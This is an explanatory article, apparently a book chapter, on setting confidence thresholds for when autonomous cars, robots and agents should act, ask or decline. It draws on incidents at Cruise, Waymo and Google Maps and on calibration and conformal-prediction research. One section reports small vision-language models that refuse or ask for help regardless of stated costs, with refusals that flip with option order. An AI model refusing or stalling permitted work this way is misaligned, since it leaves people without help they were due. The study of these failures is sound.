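### A fallback that injured a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

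Cruise told the federal regulator in its recall report that the software could pull a car out of traffic after a crash when the car should have stayed where it was. In this case, the software mistook the collision for a side impact and chose a fallback suited to that kind of crash. Pulling over would be sensible after a minor scrape on the door, since it clears the lane.

The lesson for thresholds is that a fallback is also an action and needs a threshold of its own. Suppose staying in the lane costs 40, as before. Pulling over costs 1 if nobody is under the car and 10,000 if somebody is. If q is the chance that somebody is there, pulling over is better only when

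(1 − q) × 1 + q × 10,000 < 40

which means that q must be below about one in 256. After a collision with a pedestrian whom the sensors have lost sight of, the chance is far higher than that, and the car should stay put.

A rule that a car must never move after hitting someone could also cause harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who got out of a Waymo while it was moving. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at four miles an hour and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted the vehicle. His foot was not broken. Rolling off sooner might have helped him or hurt him more. Sensors built to watch the road may not show what is under a wheel, so this is a case for holding still and quickly getting a person to look.

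Cruise lost its California permits both to deploy its cars and to test them without a human operator, as the California State Assembly notes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff and waits for the reply before going.

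This worked for the first few hours. Waymo detected some dark signals as early as noon, but requests did not far exceed their usual volume until about 5 pm, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with the state's utilities regulator. Replies then slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself.

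Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so the San Francisco County Transportation Authority confuses stops with cars when it says "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. Its account of the harm is more useful. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

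We can't tell from the stop count how many of the declines were needless. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion, and Waymo points out that nobody can always tell whether a car needed the help it got. But the company also says its cars can recognise dead signals in most contexts, and it has since changed the system so they need to ask less often. Both suggest that many of the cars could safely have driven on without waiting.

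An overall coverage figure would have hidden the problem, because the cars handled most dark signals without a long stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day, which is more than four for every long stop. Waymo also says it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was refining them to match its current scale. A check took a few seconds when the fleet was small and replies were prompt, but on the evening of the power cut it could block a junction in front of a fire engine. Waymo seems to have erred by keeping an outdated estimate of the cost of declining.

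### Closed lanes and a ban on freeways

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in freeway construction zones, where they acted when they should have declined. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

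The update didn't prevent further incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions on Route 101. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from every freeway in the state. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the company kept running on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

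A higher threshold might not have prevented these entries, because a car's confidence score can stay high when its software doesn't recognise a construction zone. When an operator can't trust the score on one type of road, it can decline every trip on that type of road until it fixes the score. This is equivalent to setting the threshold at 1 for those roads.

Most of the freeway trips that the bar prevents would have gone well, so most of these declines are needless. They do fairly little harm, though, because the system declines the freeway while planning the route. The car takes surface streets and never has to stop in a live lane.

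The bar may still cause some crashes, because longer trips mean more miles on the road and some riders will switch to human drivers. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study summarised by Safe Home Alabama (2026). A rider who switches may therefore face about three times the crash rate, although that ratio may not hold for freeways.

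On balance, the bar seems justified. Construction workers on foot can't protect themselves from a car that enters at speed, and one fix had already failed. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that, during the first pause, Waymo said its cars pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure isn't limited to freeways, so it doesn't show how rare freeway entries are. Entries can also cluster, since several cars can enter the same closure if the software misreads it, and 12 of the first 13 happened on two days.

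A narrower restriction would have kept more of the service running. California's 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A restriction could in principle have covered only the stretches with planned roadworks, but that would have relied on a complete list of closures, and on cars coping with any that weren't on it.

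### An open road marked as closed

In September 2026 Google Maps showed part of the A9, a trunk road through the Scottish Highlands, as closed when it was open. The app steered drivers off the A9 and onto a single-lane road near the villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that two-way traffic overwhelmed the smaller road and some drivers had to reverse to get out. Loupia reports that some residents couldn't leave their homes. Google said it had fixed the error, but users reported traffic problems for days afterwards.

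If the app had diverted only one car, the false closure would have delayed its driver by a few minutes. It did harm because the app gave everyone the same advice. By contrast, few people used the bridge in Hickory, so avoiding it on a doubtful report would have done little harm. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour use a trunk road and each loses half an hour on the diversion. A false closure then wastes 500 hours of drivers' time for every hour it stays on the map, not counting the villagers' losses.

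Busy roads have the advantage that evidence about them arrives fast. If phones were still moving along the A9 at normal speed, their movement would have shown within minutes that the road was open. A router could act on a closure report at once and withdraw it as soon as traffic contradicted it. Such a check seems overdue. The Courier reported that during roadworks between Perth and Luncarty, Google Maps also told drivers that the A9 was closed while it was open, and sent them through villages such as Almondbank for months. deCourville mentions a similar error on German highways in June 2025.

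Even a real closure doesn't always justify a diversion. After a closure on the A9, a critic told The Press and Journal that "sometimes it is safer just to bank people up" than to send them through villages. The police said they had agreed some diversion routes in advance because the Highlands have few alternatives. A navigation company could also agree routes in advance, and could stop recommending a small road once it has sent as many cars there as the road can take.

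### Declines that happen together

A thousand declines cause far more disruption in one evening than when spread over a month. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stalled cars in San Francisco an "operational management failure" because too many needed help at once, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

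Queueing explains much of this. If 20 remote staff each answer one request a minute and 1,000 requests arrive evenly over ten hours, fewer than two come in each minute and hardly any car has to wait. If all 1,000 arrive within ten minutes, the staff answer 200 in that time and need another 40 minutes for the rest, so the average car waits 20 minutes and the last waits 40.

The total delay to other traffic grows faster than the length of the stop. If six vehicles a minute arrive behind a stopped car and none can pass, a one-minute stop delays them by about three minutes in total. A 20-minute stop delays them by about 1,200 minutes, 400 times as much, without counting the time the queue takes to clear. Several stopped cars can also block the space other drivers would use to get around them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* that drivers will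 go around one stalled Waymo, but a few stacked up look dangerous.

Errors in a fleet share causes because the cars run the same software and meet the same conditions. The estimated cost of declining should therefore include days when hundreds of cars decline together, weighted by the share of all declines that happen on those days. Timing a single car on an ordinary day would miss these surges. If 5% of declines happen in a surge, and each of those costs 400 instead of 1, the average cost of a decline is about 21, of which 20 comes from surges.

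Using this average everywhere would make the cars take too many risks on ordinary days. The threshold could fall during a surge, when waiting does more harm, but then the cars would take more risks just when the streets are most confusing. Giving them better information is safer. Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives a car there a good explanation for a dark signal. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a company director explains that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote staff at a dark signal. The car has good reason to be more confident, and one answer replaces hundreds of identical questions. But a wrong answer would also reach the whole fleet, so someone should confirm the power cut before marking the region.

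Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. An operator can use such an alert to bring cars in while they can still reach a parking space. Many cars may also have to leave at once. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can tell a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports. If every car takes the same street out, the order could create a new jam, so the software should spread them over several exits.

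A company that runs driverless cars can work out in advance how many cars its staff can support. If 800 cars each need advice every ten minutes during a power cut, they send 80 requests a minute, and 20 people who each answer one a minute can handle only a quarter of them. The company needs four times as many staff, a quarter as many cars, or a way to answer many cars at once. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of remote operators to cars, and Waymo declined to disclose it, so the city can't do this calculation.

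## Checking that the confidence score can support the threshold

Once a designer has estimated both costs, Chow's rule gives a threshold. The desert assistant, for example, should suggest the track only if it is at least 98.8% likely to be passable. The assistant compares its confidence score with that figure. This works only if tracks that score 0.988 turn out to be passable about 98.8% of the time. The designer has to check this against past cases, and may find that no threshold is good enough.

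### Where the score comes from

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The simplest confidence scores use these probabilities directly. Multiplying them over a whole sentence penalises long sentences, because each extra token lowers the product. KnowNo, a robot planner from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model lists four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model picks one by its letter. The probability of each letter is the score for that option.

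The same approach works for some models that control motors. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the tokens that set a robot arm's next movement. They used the average as the estimated chance that the whole task would succeed, although the models had only learned to predict the next movement.

A designer who can't see the token probabilities can count how often repeated answers agree. Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 varied prompts. The method did well at some settings, but it took 20 times as much computation, and in some scenes the right step never came up and therefore scored zero. Twenty answers are too few for a high threshold, because a model that gives a different answer one time in ten will still give the same answer 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Agreement can also hide an error, because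 a model that misreads a label once will probably misread it every time.

Asking the model to state its confidence takes less computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. Refusals are also an unreliable sign of doubt, because in some models they depend on the prompt's layout.

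An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. A version that takes less compute, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one model many times with random parts switched off. Designers can also combine several signals into one score, as CATWAY does.

### Calibration and ranking

To check a score, a designer needs cases that the model did not train on and for which someone knows the right answer. The designer sorts them by score, divides them into groups, and compares each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right. A plot of these pairs is a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error summarises it in one number, the average gap between the two figures, weighted by the size of each group:

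calibration error = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |share right − average score|

An agent can have a low calibration error overall and still be seriously overconfident at the top of the scale. Suppose its scores are perfectly calibrated on 950 of 1,000 cases. The other 50 cases all have a score of 0.99, but the agent is right on only 45 of them. That is a gap of 0.09 on 5% of the cases, so the overall calibration error is only 0.0045. But if the threshold is 0.98 and those 50 cases are the only ones above it, the agent will be wrong ten times as often as its score implies. The designer should therefore check calibration among the cases on which the agent would act.

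A confidence score needs to be well calibrated, and it also needs to rank answers, so that right ones tend to score higher than wrong ones. If a model is right 63.5% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.635, its calibration error is zero, but the score can't help anyone decide when to act. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and ranking.

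Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) studied a model for a wearable device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or poor coordination. The model predicts what a person in a kitchen will do next, such as reach or pour, and it was right only 40% of the time. Its confidence was far too high, with a calibration error of 0.403. The researchers fitted a curve that replaced each score with the share of right answers at that score in separate data. This cut the calibration error to 0.039 but left accuracy at about 40%.

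Such a curve changes the scores but keeps the cases in essentially the same order, so it can't improve a poor ranking. In a replay of recorded kitchen work with a threshold of 0.5, recalibration by a simpler method raised the share of actions that were correct from 62% to 80%, but the device acted less than half as often. Much of the gain probably came from acting less, and a much higher threshold on the original scores might have had a similar effect. Recalibration is still worth doing, because a threshold derived from costs assumes a calibrated score.

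Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction 20 times, then averaged the robot's confidence across the wordings. The robot still acted only on the original instruction. The averaging cut calibration error by as much as 40% for one model.

### When no threshold is high enough

Gaus and colleagues compared seven confidence scores for activity recognition. Four came from the model's output probabilities, two from Monte Carlo dropout and one from an ensemble of three models. On EGO4D, a set of first-person videos, the model distinguished seven activities with 63.5% accuracy. When thresholds were set to give every score the same coverage, each of the other six scores led to the same decision as the first in at least 97.8% of cases.

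Moving the threshold affected the collision rate far more than changing the confidence score did. Gaus and colleagues fed the predictions to a simulated robot that had to either wait or steer left, right or straight ahead through a narrow passage. The collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 as they loosened the threshold from a setting meant to let the robot act on half of the predictions to one meant to let it act on 90%. When they compared confidence scores with the robot acting equally often, the collision rates were nearly equal.

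The simulation used an arbitrary rule to turn each activity into a direction, so its collision rates are weak evidence of how often real robots would collide. But the result suggests that a designer with a reasonable confidence score should work on the threshold before building an ensemble.

The most worrying result is that Gaus and colleagues found errors in 19.9% of even the most confident tenth of the EGO4D predictions, compared with 36.5% of all predictions. By Chow's rule, acting on that tenth is better than declining only if an error is less than about five times as bad as declining. With the two watering cans, an error is ten times as bad, so the robot would do better to ask every time.

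A smaller slice might be more accurate, but the test set has only 1,875 cases, so the top 1% contains about 19. Even if all 19 were right, that would prove little, because a model with a 14% error rate would get 19 in a row right about 6% of the time.

Even the highest confidence scores may not mean that an agent's answers are accurate enough to act on. Setting the threshold at 0.99 on the raw score does not guarantee 99% accuracy. If the agent is right in only 80% of the cases that score above 0.99, and a wrong action is harmful enough to require 99% accuracy, the agent should decline every request of that kind until somebody improves the model or makes its errors less harmful.

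A weak model's confidence scores may also fail to rank errors reliably. When Gaus and colleagues trained the same model on smaller shares of the data, this happened below about 33% accuracy on one dataset, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on a third, so designers can't look up a general cutoff.

### Setting a cut-off from past cases

Conformal prediction does not require calibrated scores. It uses past cases to find a cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen average rate. KnowNo applied it to robots that follow spoken orders, in these steps:

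1. Collect past situations like the ones the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right next step in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. Record the probability that the language model gave to the right step in each situation.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. Sort the N recorded probabilities from highest to lowest and take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 situations and an error rate of 15%, that is the 341st. This probability is the cut-off.
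4. In a new situation, keep every option whose probability is at or above the cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

This works because, if the new situation resembles the 400 old ones, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places when ranked among them. The right step therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of scoring at or above the cut-off. Ren and colleagues also tightened the target a little in case the 400 old situations were an unlucky sample.

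In one example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.44, the metal bowl 0.41, and the other options 0.08 or less. Only the two bowls score above the cut-off of 0.21, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues recorded the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in each task. Using the cut-off derived from these probabilities at every step gives a guarantee for the whole task.

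KnowNo also ran on real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of choosing the right plan 75% of the time. Over 50 runs it chose the right plan 76% of the time, but it asked for help in 92% of the runs. In an office kitchen, a robot on wheels had a target of 85% and chose the right plan 87% of the time, asking for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it would have been right 62% of the time. With a simpler method, which adds up the model's probabilities until they pass a set total, the robot had to ask in 81% of cases to reach the same 87%.

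The language models in these tests are long out of date, and a current one would probably need to ask for help less often, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two answer letters, plans were still right 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases.

The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of step, not its physical execution. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, and a task counts as a success even if the person supplied the answer. If the 13% of plans that were wrong all came from the 33% of cases in which the robot didn't ask, 39% of the plans it made without help were wrong.

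A robot can be left with a single option and still have low confidence in it. With a cut-off of 0.21, a robot that gives one option 0.40 and four others 0.15 each keeps only the first and acts on it. The average over many cases may still meet the target, but Chow's rule would allow this action only if an error were less than 1.7 times as bad as asking a question.

The guarantee also gives every error the same weight. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave, which can start a fire, counts as one failure, just like fetching the wrong snack. A robot could meet an 85% target while making all its errors on the dangerous orders.

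### Putting harm into the limit

Conformal risk control replaces right and wrong with a loss between 0 and 1. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, used it for agents that operate a phone on their owner's behalf, where a wrong tap can send money to a stranger. A separate model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent carries out the action if the score is no higher than a cut-off, τ. For each of n past actions, the loss L(τ) is 1 if the action was harmful and the agent would have carried it out at that cut-off, and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses a risk budget, α, and takes the highest cut-off for which

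(L₁(τ) + L₂(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator covers the case where the next action is as bad as possible. With 999 past actions and a budget of 1%, the cut-off can let through at most nine harmful actions. The expected loss per action stays within the budget if new actions resemble the old ones.

The loss can take values between 0 and 1, so a designer could count an injury as 1 and a spilled drink as 0.01. A budget of 0.001 would then allow one injury in 1,000 actions, or one spill in ten. The calibration then reflects the loss matrix, but the budget still limits only the average loss, so enough safe actions, such as folding towels, can offset a risky move with a hot pan.

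Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the agent declined. If the agent carries out a quarter of its proposals, up to 4% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

Iqbal and Kumar used the same formula to limit how often their damaged walking robots picked a route they couldn't reliably complete, and they note that it doesn't limit falls. Tighter limits led to many more declines. For the humanoids, one of the planners that could switch routes declined 22% of missions at a limit of 10% and 60% at a limit of 2%. With 100 robots to calibrate on, the planner has to decline every mission if the limit is below 1/101, or about 1%, even if none of those robots ever picks a bad route.

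Calibrating on single decisions misses how one decision affects the next. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore calibrated on whole tasks. They had a simulated robot arm attempt 200 tasks at each of ten candidate thresholds. For each threshold, they calculated the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the allowed limit. A threshold passed if that probability was at most 0.5%, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of the ten to at most 5%. They chose the passing threshold with the fewest requests for help.

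The robots met their success targets in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set, and the exception reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. But the targets ranged from 35% to 80%, so even the highest allowed one task in five to fail. The three models asked for help at 21%, 33% and 49% of decision points on average. On the longest tasks, one model asked at 66% of decision points and completed only 43% of the tasks. Another trained program answered these requests, whereas a person would hardly put up with so many.

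Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of score can matter. They trained a small network to predict how far the robot's next movement would be from an expert's. With this score, one model completed 72.0% of its tasks and asked at 49% of decision points, compared with 70.2% and 59% for a score based on the spread of the model's own probabilities. The seven scores that Gaus and colleagues compared may have been so alike because they all relied on models trained for the same recognition task, whereas a score trained on actual mistakes adds information that the others lack.

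### The limit set by the number of trials

Suppose a robot completes n trials without an error. If its true error rate were 0.001, the chance of such a run would be 0.999ⁿ. To rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given limit is three divided by that limit. For a limit of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 trials, or about 4,700 if one of them produces an error.

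| Highest acceptable error rate | Example | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Choosing between two watering cans | 29 |
| 1.2% | The desert track, if 80% of drivers turn back | About 250 |
| 0.25% | The desert track, if nobody turns back | About 1,200 |
| 0.1% | An error that costs 1,000 times as much as declining | About 3,000 |
| 0.05% | One step of a 20-step task with a 1% risk budget | About 6,000 |
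| 0.01% | A small bridge on a rainy night | About 30,000 |
| One in a billion | A hard cap on the risk of death | About 3 billion |

Only trials in which the robot would have acted count towards these totals. If it acts on a tenth of requests, 3,000 trials require 30,000 requests. At five minutes each, 3,000 physical trials take 250 hours. Repeating the same order in the same kitchen also gives much less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

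Updates make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues let their robot store and reuse the expert's corrections, which changed both its actions and its scores. The old threshold's guarantee no longer held, so they ran a new set of trials after each round. That is manageable in a simulator with a 20% failure limit, but a company that updates its robots monthly can't easily run 3,000 physical trials each time.

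Conformal risk control guarantees only that the average risk over many possible calibration sets will meet the budget. As few as 999 harmless cases satisfy its formula for a budget of 0.001, but a system with an error rate of 0.002, twice the budget, would get through 999 trials without an error about 14% of the time.

When testing the confidence score would take more than a few thousand trials, something else has to provide the safety, such as an independent check. If the robot gets one action in 100 wrong and a second system misses one in 100 of those errors, only one action in 10,000 is both wrong and undetected. A designer can test each rate with about 300 trials, using staged errors for the second system, so the total is 600 trials instead of 30,000. The rates can be multiplied only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same camera, a smear on the lens can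 make both fail, so the check should use a different sensor, such as a force gauge in the wrist.

A physical interlock is a mechanism that prevents or weakens a dangerous movement whatever the software does. A clutch that slips above a certain force, for example, stops an arm from crushing a hand. Interlocks lower the threshold because they reduce the harm from a wrong action, though not its probability. If a clutch makes an error ten times as bad as declining instead of 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.90, and 29 error-free trials are enough to support it. Engineers also have to test the clutch, but that is much easier because a clutch behaves the same way in every kitchen.

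### Confidence that changes during a movement

The calibration of a robot's confidence can change during a task. Zollo and Zemel measured confidence at 100 points during each of 500 simulated runs per set of tasks. Calibration improved until about the middle of the task, then levelled off or got worse. At the start, the robot has seen little of the scene. Near the end, the model may assign high confidence to its next movement even though the task has already failed, for example because the robot has dropped the bottle it was carrying. Lin, Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern in software agents, but averaging over all stages hid the late overconfidence. Designers should therefore check calibration separately for each stage of a task.

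Zollo and Zemel sketched a rule that accounts for the stage of the task, which was to put a wine bottle on a rack. The arm halts if its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage and the gripper is touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one run, confidence fell sharply early on, and the rule would have halted the arm before it knocked the bottle over. In another, the rule would have interrupted a grasp that later succeeded. They applied the rule only to recorded runs whose lengths they already knew. A working robot would have to estimate how far along it was.

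In the interrupted grasp, the robot declined needlessly while its gripper was partly closed around a bottle. As with the car in the tunnel, declining does more harm once the robot has started. If the harm is rated 100 for a wrong action, 10 for not starting, and 30 for stopping halfway, because the bottle may fall, the robot needs a confidence of 0.90 to begin but only 0.70 to carry on.

Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle gave their wearable device separate on and off thresholds of this kind, though for a different reason. With a single threshold, the device would switch on and off in short bursts when confidence hovered around it, which could throw the wearer off balance. The device starts to help when confidence rises above the upper threshold and stops when it falls below the lower one. After each switch, it ignores further changes for a fixed short time. They have so far tested this only by replaying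 recordings of ordinary kitchen work, in which the movements are much smoother than those of someone with a tremor.

The off threshold should be lower than the on threshold only if stopping halfway is worse than never starting. When an arm with an empty gripper moves towards a person's face, stopping does almost no harm, so the arm should stop at the first serious drop in confidence. The waiting time after each switch also needs an exception for emergencies, or the device could keep pushing briefly after its confidence has collapsed.

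### Changed conditions and new objects

Every guarantee above assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Gaus and colleagues tested two ways this assumption could fail. In one test, they deleted half of the frames from the EGO4D videos. Accuracy fell only slightly, to about 61%, and the score ranked errors about as well as before.

Unfamiliar activities were a much bigger problem. The model was trained without a fifth of the activities and then tested on them. Its confidence averaged 73.8% on the activities it had never seen and 66.3% on those it had. The score's AUROC for detecting new activities was 0.35, which is worse than chance. The model probably assigned each new activity to the most similar one it knew. When the missing activities were the rarest ones, the AUROC rose to 0.67. The greatest danger may therefore come from new things that look like familiar ones, such as drain cleaner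 in a bottle shaped like a juice bottle. Raising the threshold won't help in such cases, and could even increase the share of the robot's actions that involve unfamiliar objects.

Designers can calibrate on harder cases. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, worked with detectors that read a robot model's internal signals and raise an alarm when a task is likely to fail. Detectors calibrated in familiar scenes become less reliable with clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions. The researchers deliberately changed scenes and instructions, ran the robots again, and added these runs to the training and calibration data. On a real arm, a measure of how well the detector separated failed runs from successful ones rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for one robot model and from 0.55 to 0.67 for another. (They computed it over a limited range of settings, so 0.5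 doesn't correspond to a coin toss here.)

The improved detectors were still far from dependable. On the F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, the detector for the first model improved from 0.41 to 0.54. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. For the second model, the improved detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for constant alarms. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may fail on kinds of change they didn't include.

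If the designer knows how conditions have changed, reweighting can help. Feng and colleagues weight each calibration case by how common its conditions are in use, divided by how common they were in the calibration data. If 5% of a robot's calibration runs took place in dim light but 50% of its work does, each dim run should get ten times its original weight. This fails when the calibration data contain no dim runs, because there is nothing to reweight.

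The agent needs a separate test to detect unfamiliar cases that nobody anticipated, and it should decline them. Iqbal and Kumar had each damaged robot attempt two fairly safe movements first. If its responses were too unlike those of the robots in the training data, it declined every mission. They then tested four-legged robots with worse damage than any in the calibration set. These robots picked bad routes on fewer than 5% of missions, although the guarantee no longer applied to them. They declined 45% to 61% of their missions, compared with 7% to 32% for robots with familiar damage.

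## Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

Chow's rule has a single threshold because it treats declining as one option with one fixed loss. A robot that can talk can decline either by asking a question and acting on the reply, or by refusing and leaving the job undone. The loss from asking depends on what the robot does with the reply, and the loss from refusing depends on whether the order was good.

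A question is worth asking only if the reply might change what the robot does. If someone wants a cup and only one is clean, the robot will bring that cup whatever they say, so asking which one they want wastes their time. Asking is also pointless if the person has no idea of the answer. A robot should ask when the benefit of the reply outweighs, on average, the time and effort of asking.

### What a reply is worth

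Pathak and Krishna worked out this comparison for a robot arm that has just failed at a task and has to diagnose why. Each possible cause has one prepared repair, such as squeezing harder if the grip was too weak. They measure each action in retries. The correct repair counts as 1, and a wrong one adds 10 because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start again. A question counts as 3. The person answering names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

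If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

If the robot asks, it pays 3 for the question, then 1 after a right reply or 11 after a wrong one. After an unhelpful reply it has to fall back on its own diagnosis, which costs 11 − 10p. The total is

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when p, the probability that the robot is right, is 5/8.5, or about 0.59. The robot should ask below that threshold and act above it. At p = 0.4, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At p = 0.8, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

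For other prices, the threshold is (8 − price) / 8.5.

| Price of a question | Ask if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 8 or more | Never ask |

A robot that is more than 94% sure of the cause has no reason to ask, even if asking carries no penalty. When the person names a cause, it is the right one 94% of the time (0.80/0.85), so a robot that is surer than that would do worse by following the reply. If the person were always right, the threshold at a penalty of 3 for asking would be 0.70 instead of 0.59.

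Misunderstandings lower the threshold too. In most of the experiment, the simulated person named the cause in nearly the same words as the robot's list of options. When Pathak and Krishna reworded the replies as a bystander might put them, for example "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", the share of correct final diagnoses fell from 79% to 54% for one AI model and from 77% to 48% for another, but did not drop much for two others. Suppose a robot identifies the right cause after only 50% of its questions and a wrong one after 35%. At a price of 3, its threshold falls to 0.24, the same as if the price had doubled. Such a robot would do better to offer choices in its own vocabulary, such as "Was it too heavy or too slippery?"

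### Models that ignored the price

Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six fairly small open vision-language models and told them the penalties. From camera images alone, the models diagnosed failures no better than a program that always guesses the most common cause. The two models they studied most closely were right about 32% of the time on grasp failures, in which an object slips out of the gripper. At that accuracy, asking is better than acting if the penalty for a question is below about 5.3, so the models should have asked at penalties of 1 and 3 and acted at 6 and 10.

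On grasp failures, three of the six models always asked, even when the penalty for asking equaled the extra damage from a wrong repair. A fourth asked less as the penalty rose, but only went from 97% of failures to 77%. A fifth asked 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was low. The sixth asked 11% to 89% of the time, depending on how the prompt described the task, but the penalty had no effect.

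Refusals were just as unreliable. In a separate test, the models could answer that the cause "cannot be determined". When Pathak and Krishna moved this option from the bottom of the list to the top, refusals fell from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type. With the option at the top, the model Qwen2.5-VL picked the second option on 33 of 35 grasp failures. A designer who had tried only the original order would have thought it was cautious. Two models kept refusing on grasp failures in every arrangement, but no model's refusals depended on whether the images showed the cause.

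Asking still helped. When the four models with enough data asked, they were right 70% to 81% of the time, roughly as often as the person who answered them. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend that an engineer, rather than the model, decide when the robot should ask. Before deployment, the engineer stages failures of each type, measures how often the robot diagnoses them correctly, and uses the formula to decide whether it should ask about that type by default.

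This is cruder than setting a threshold for each case, because the robot treats every dropped object alike. But confidence scores would have added little for four of the models. Using the best available score to choose which failures to ask about captured at most 8% of the possible saving for those models, but Pixtral's token probabilities captured 56%. The test included only 35 or 36 failures of each type, which is enough to show that a model ignores a tenfold change in price but too few to rank the models.

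### Reading another sensor first

A robot may be able to get the missing information without interrupting anyone. Pathak and Krishna gave the models a third option of checking the force readings from the wrist and gripper, with a penalty of 0.5.

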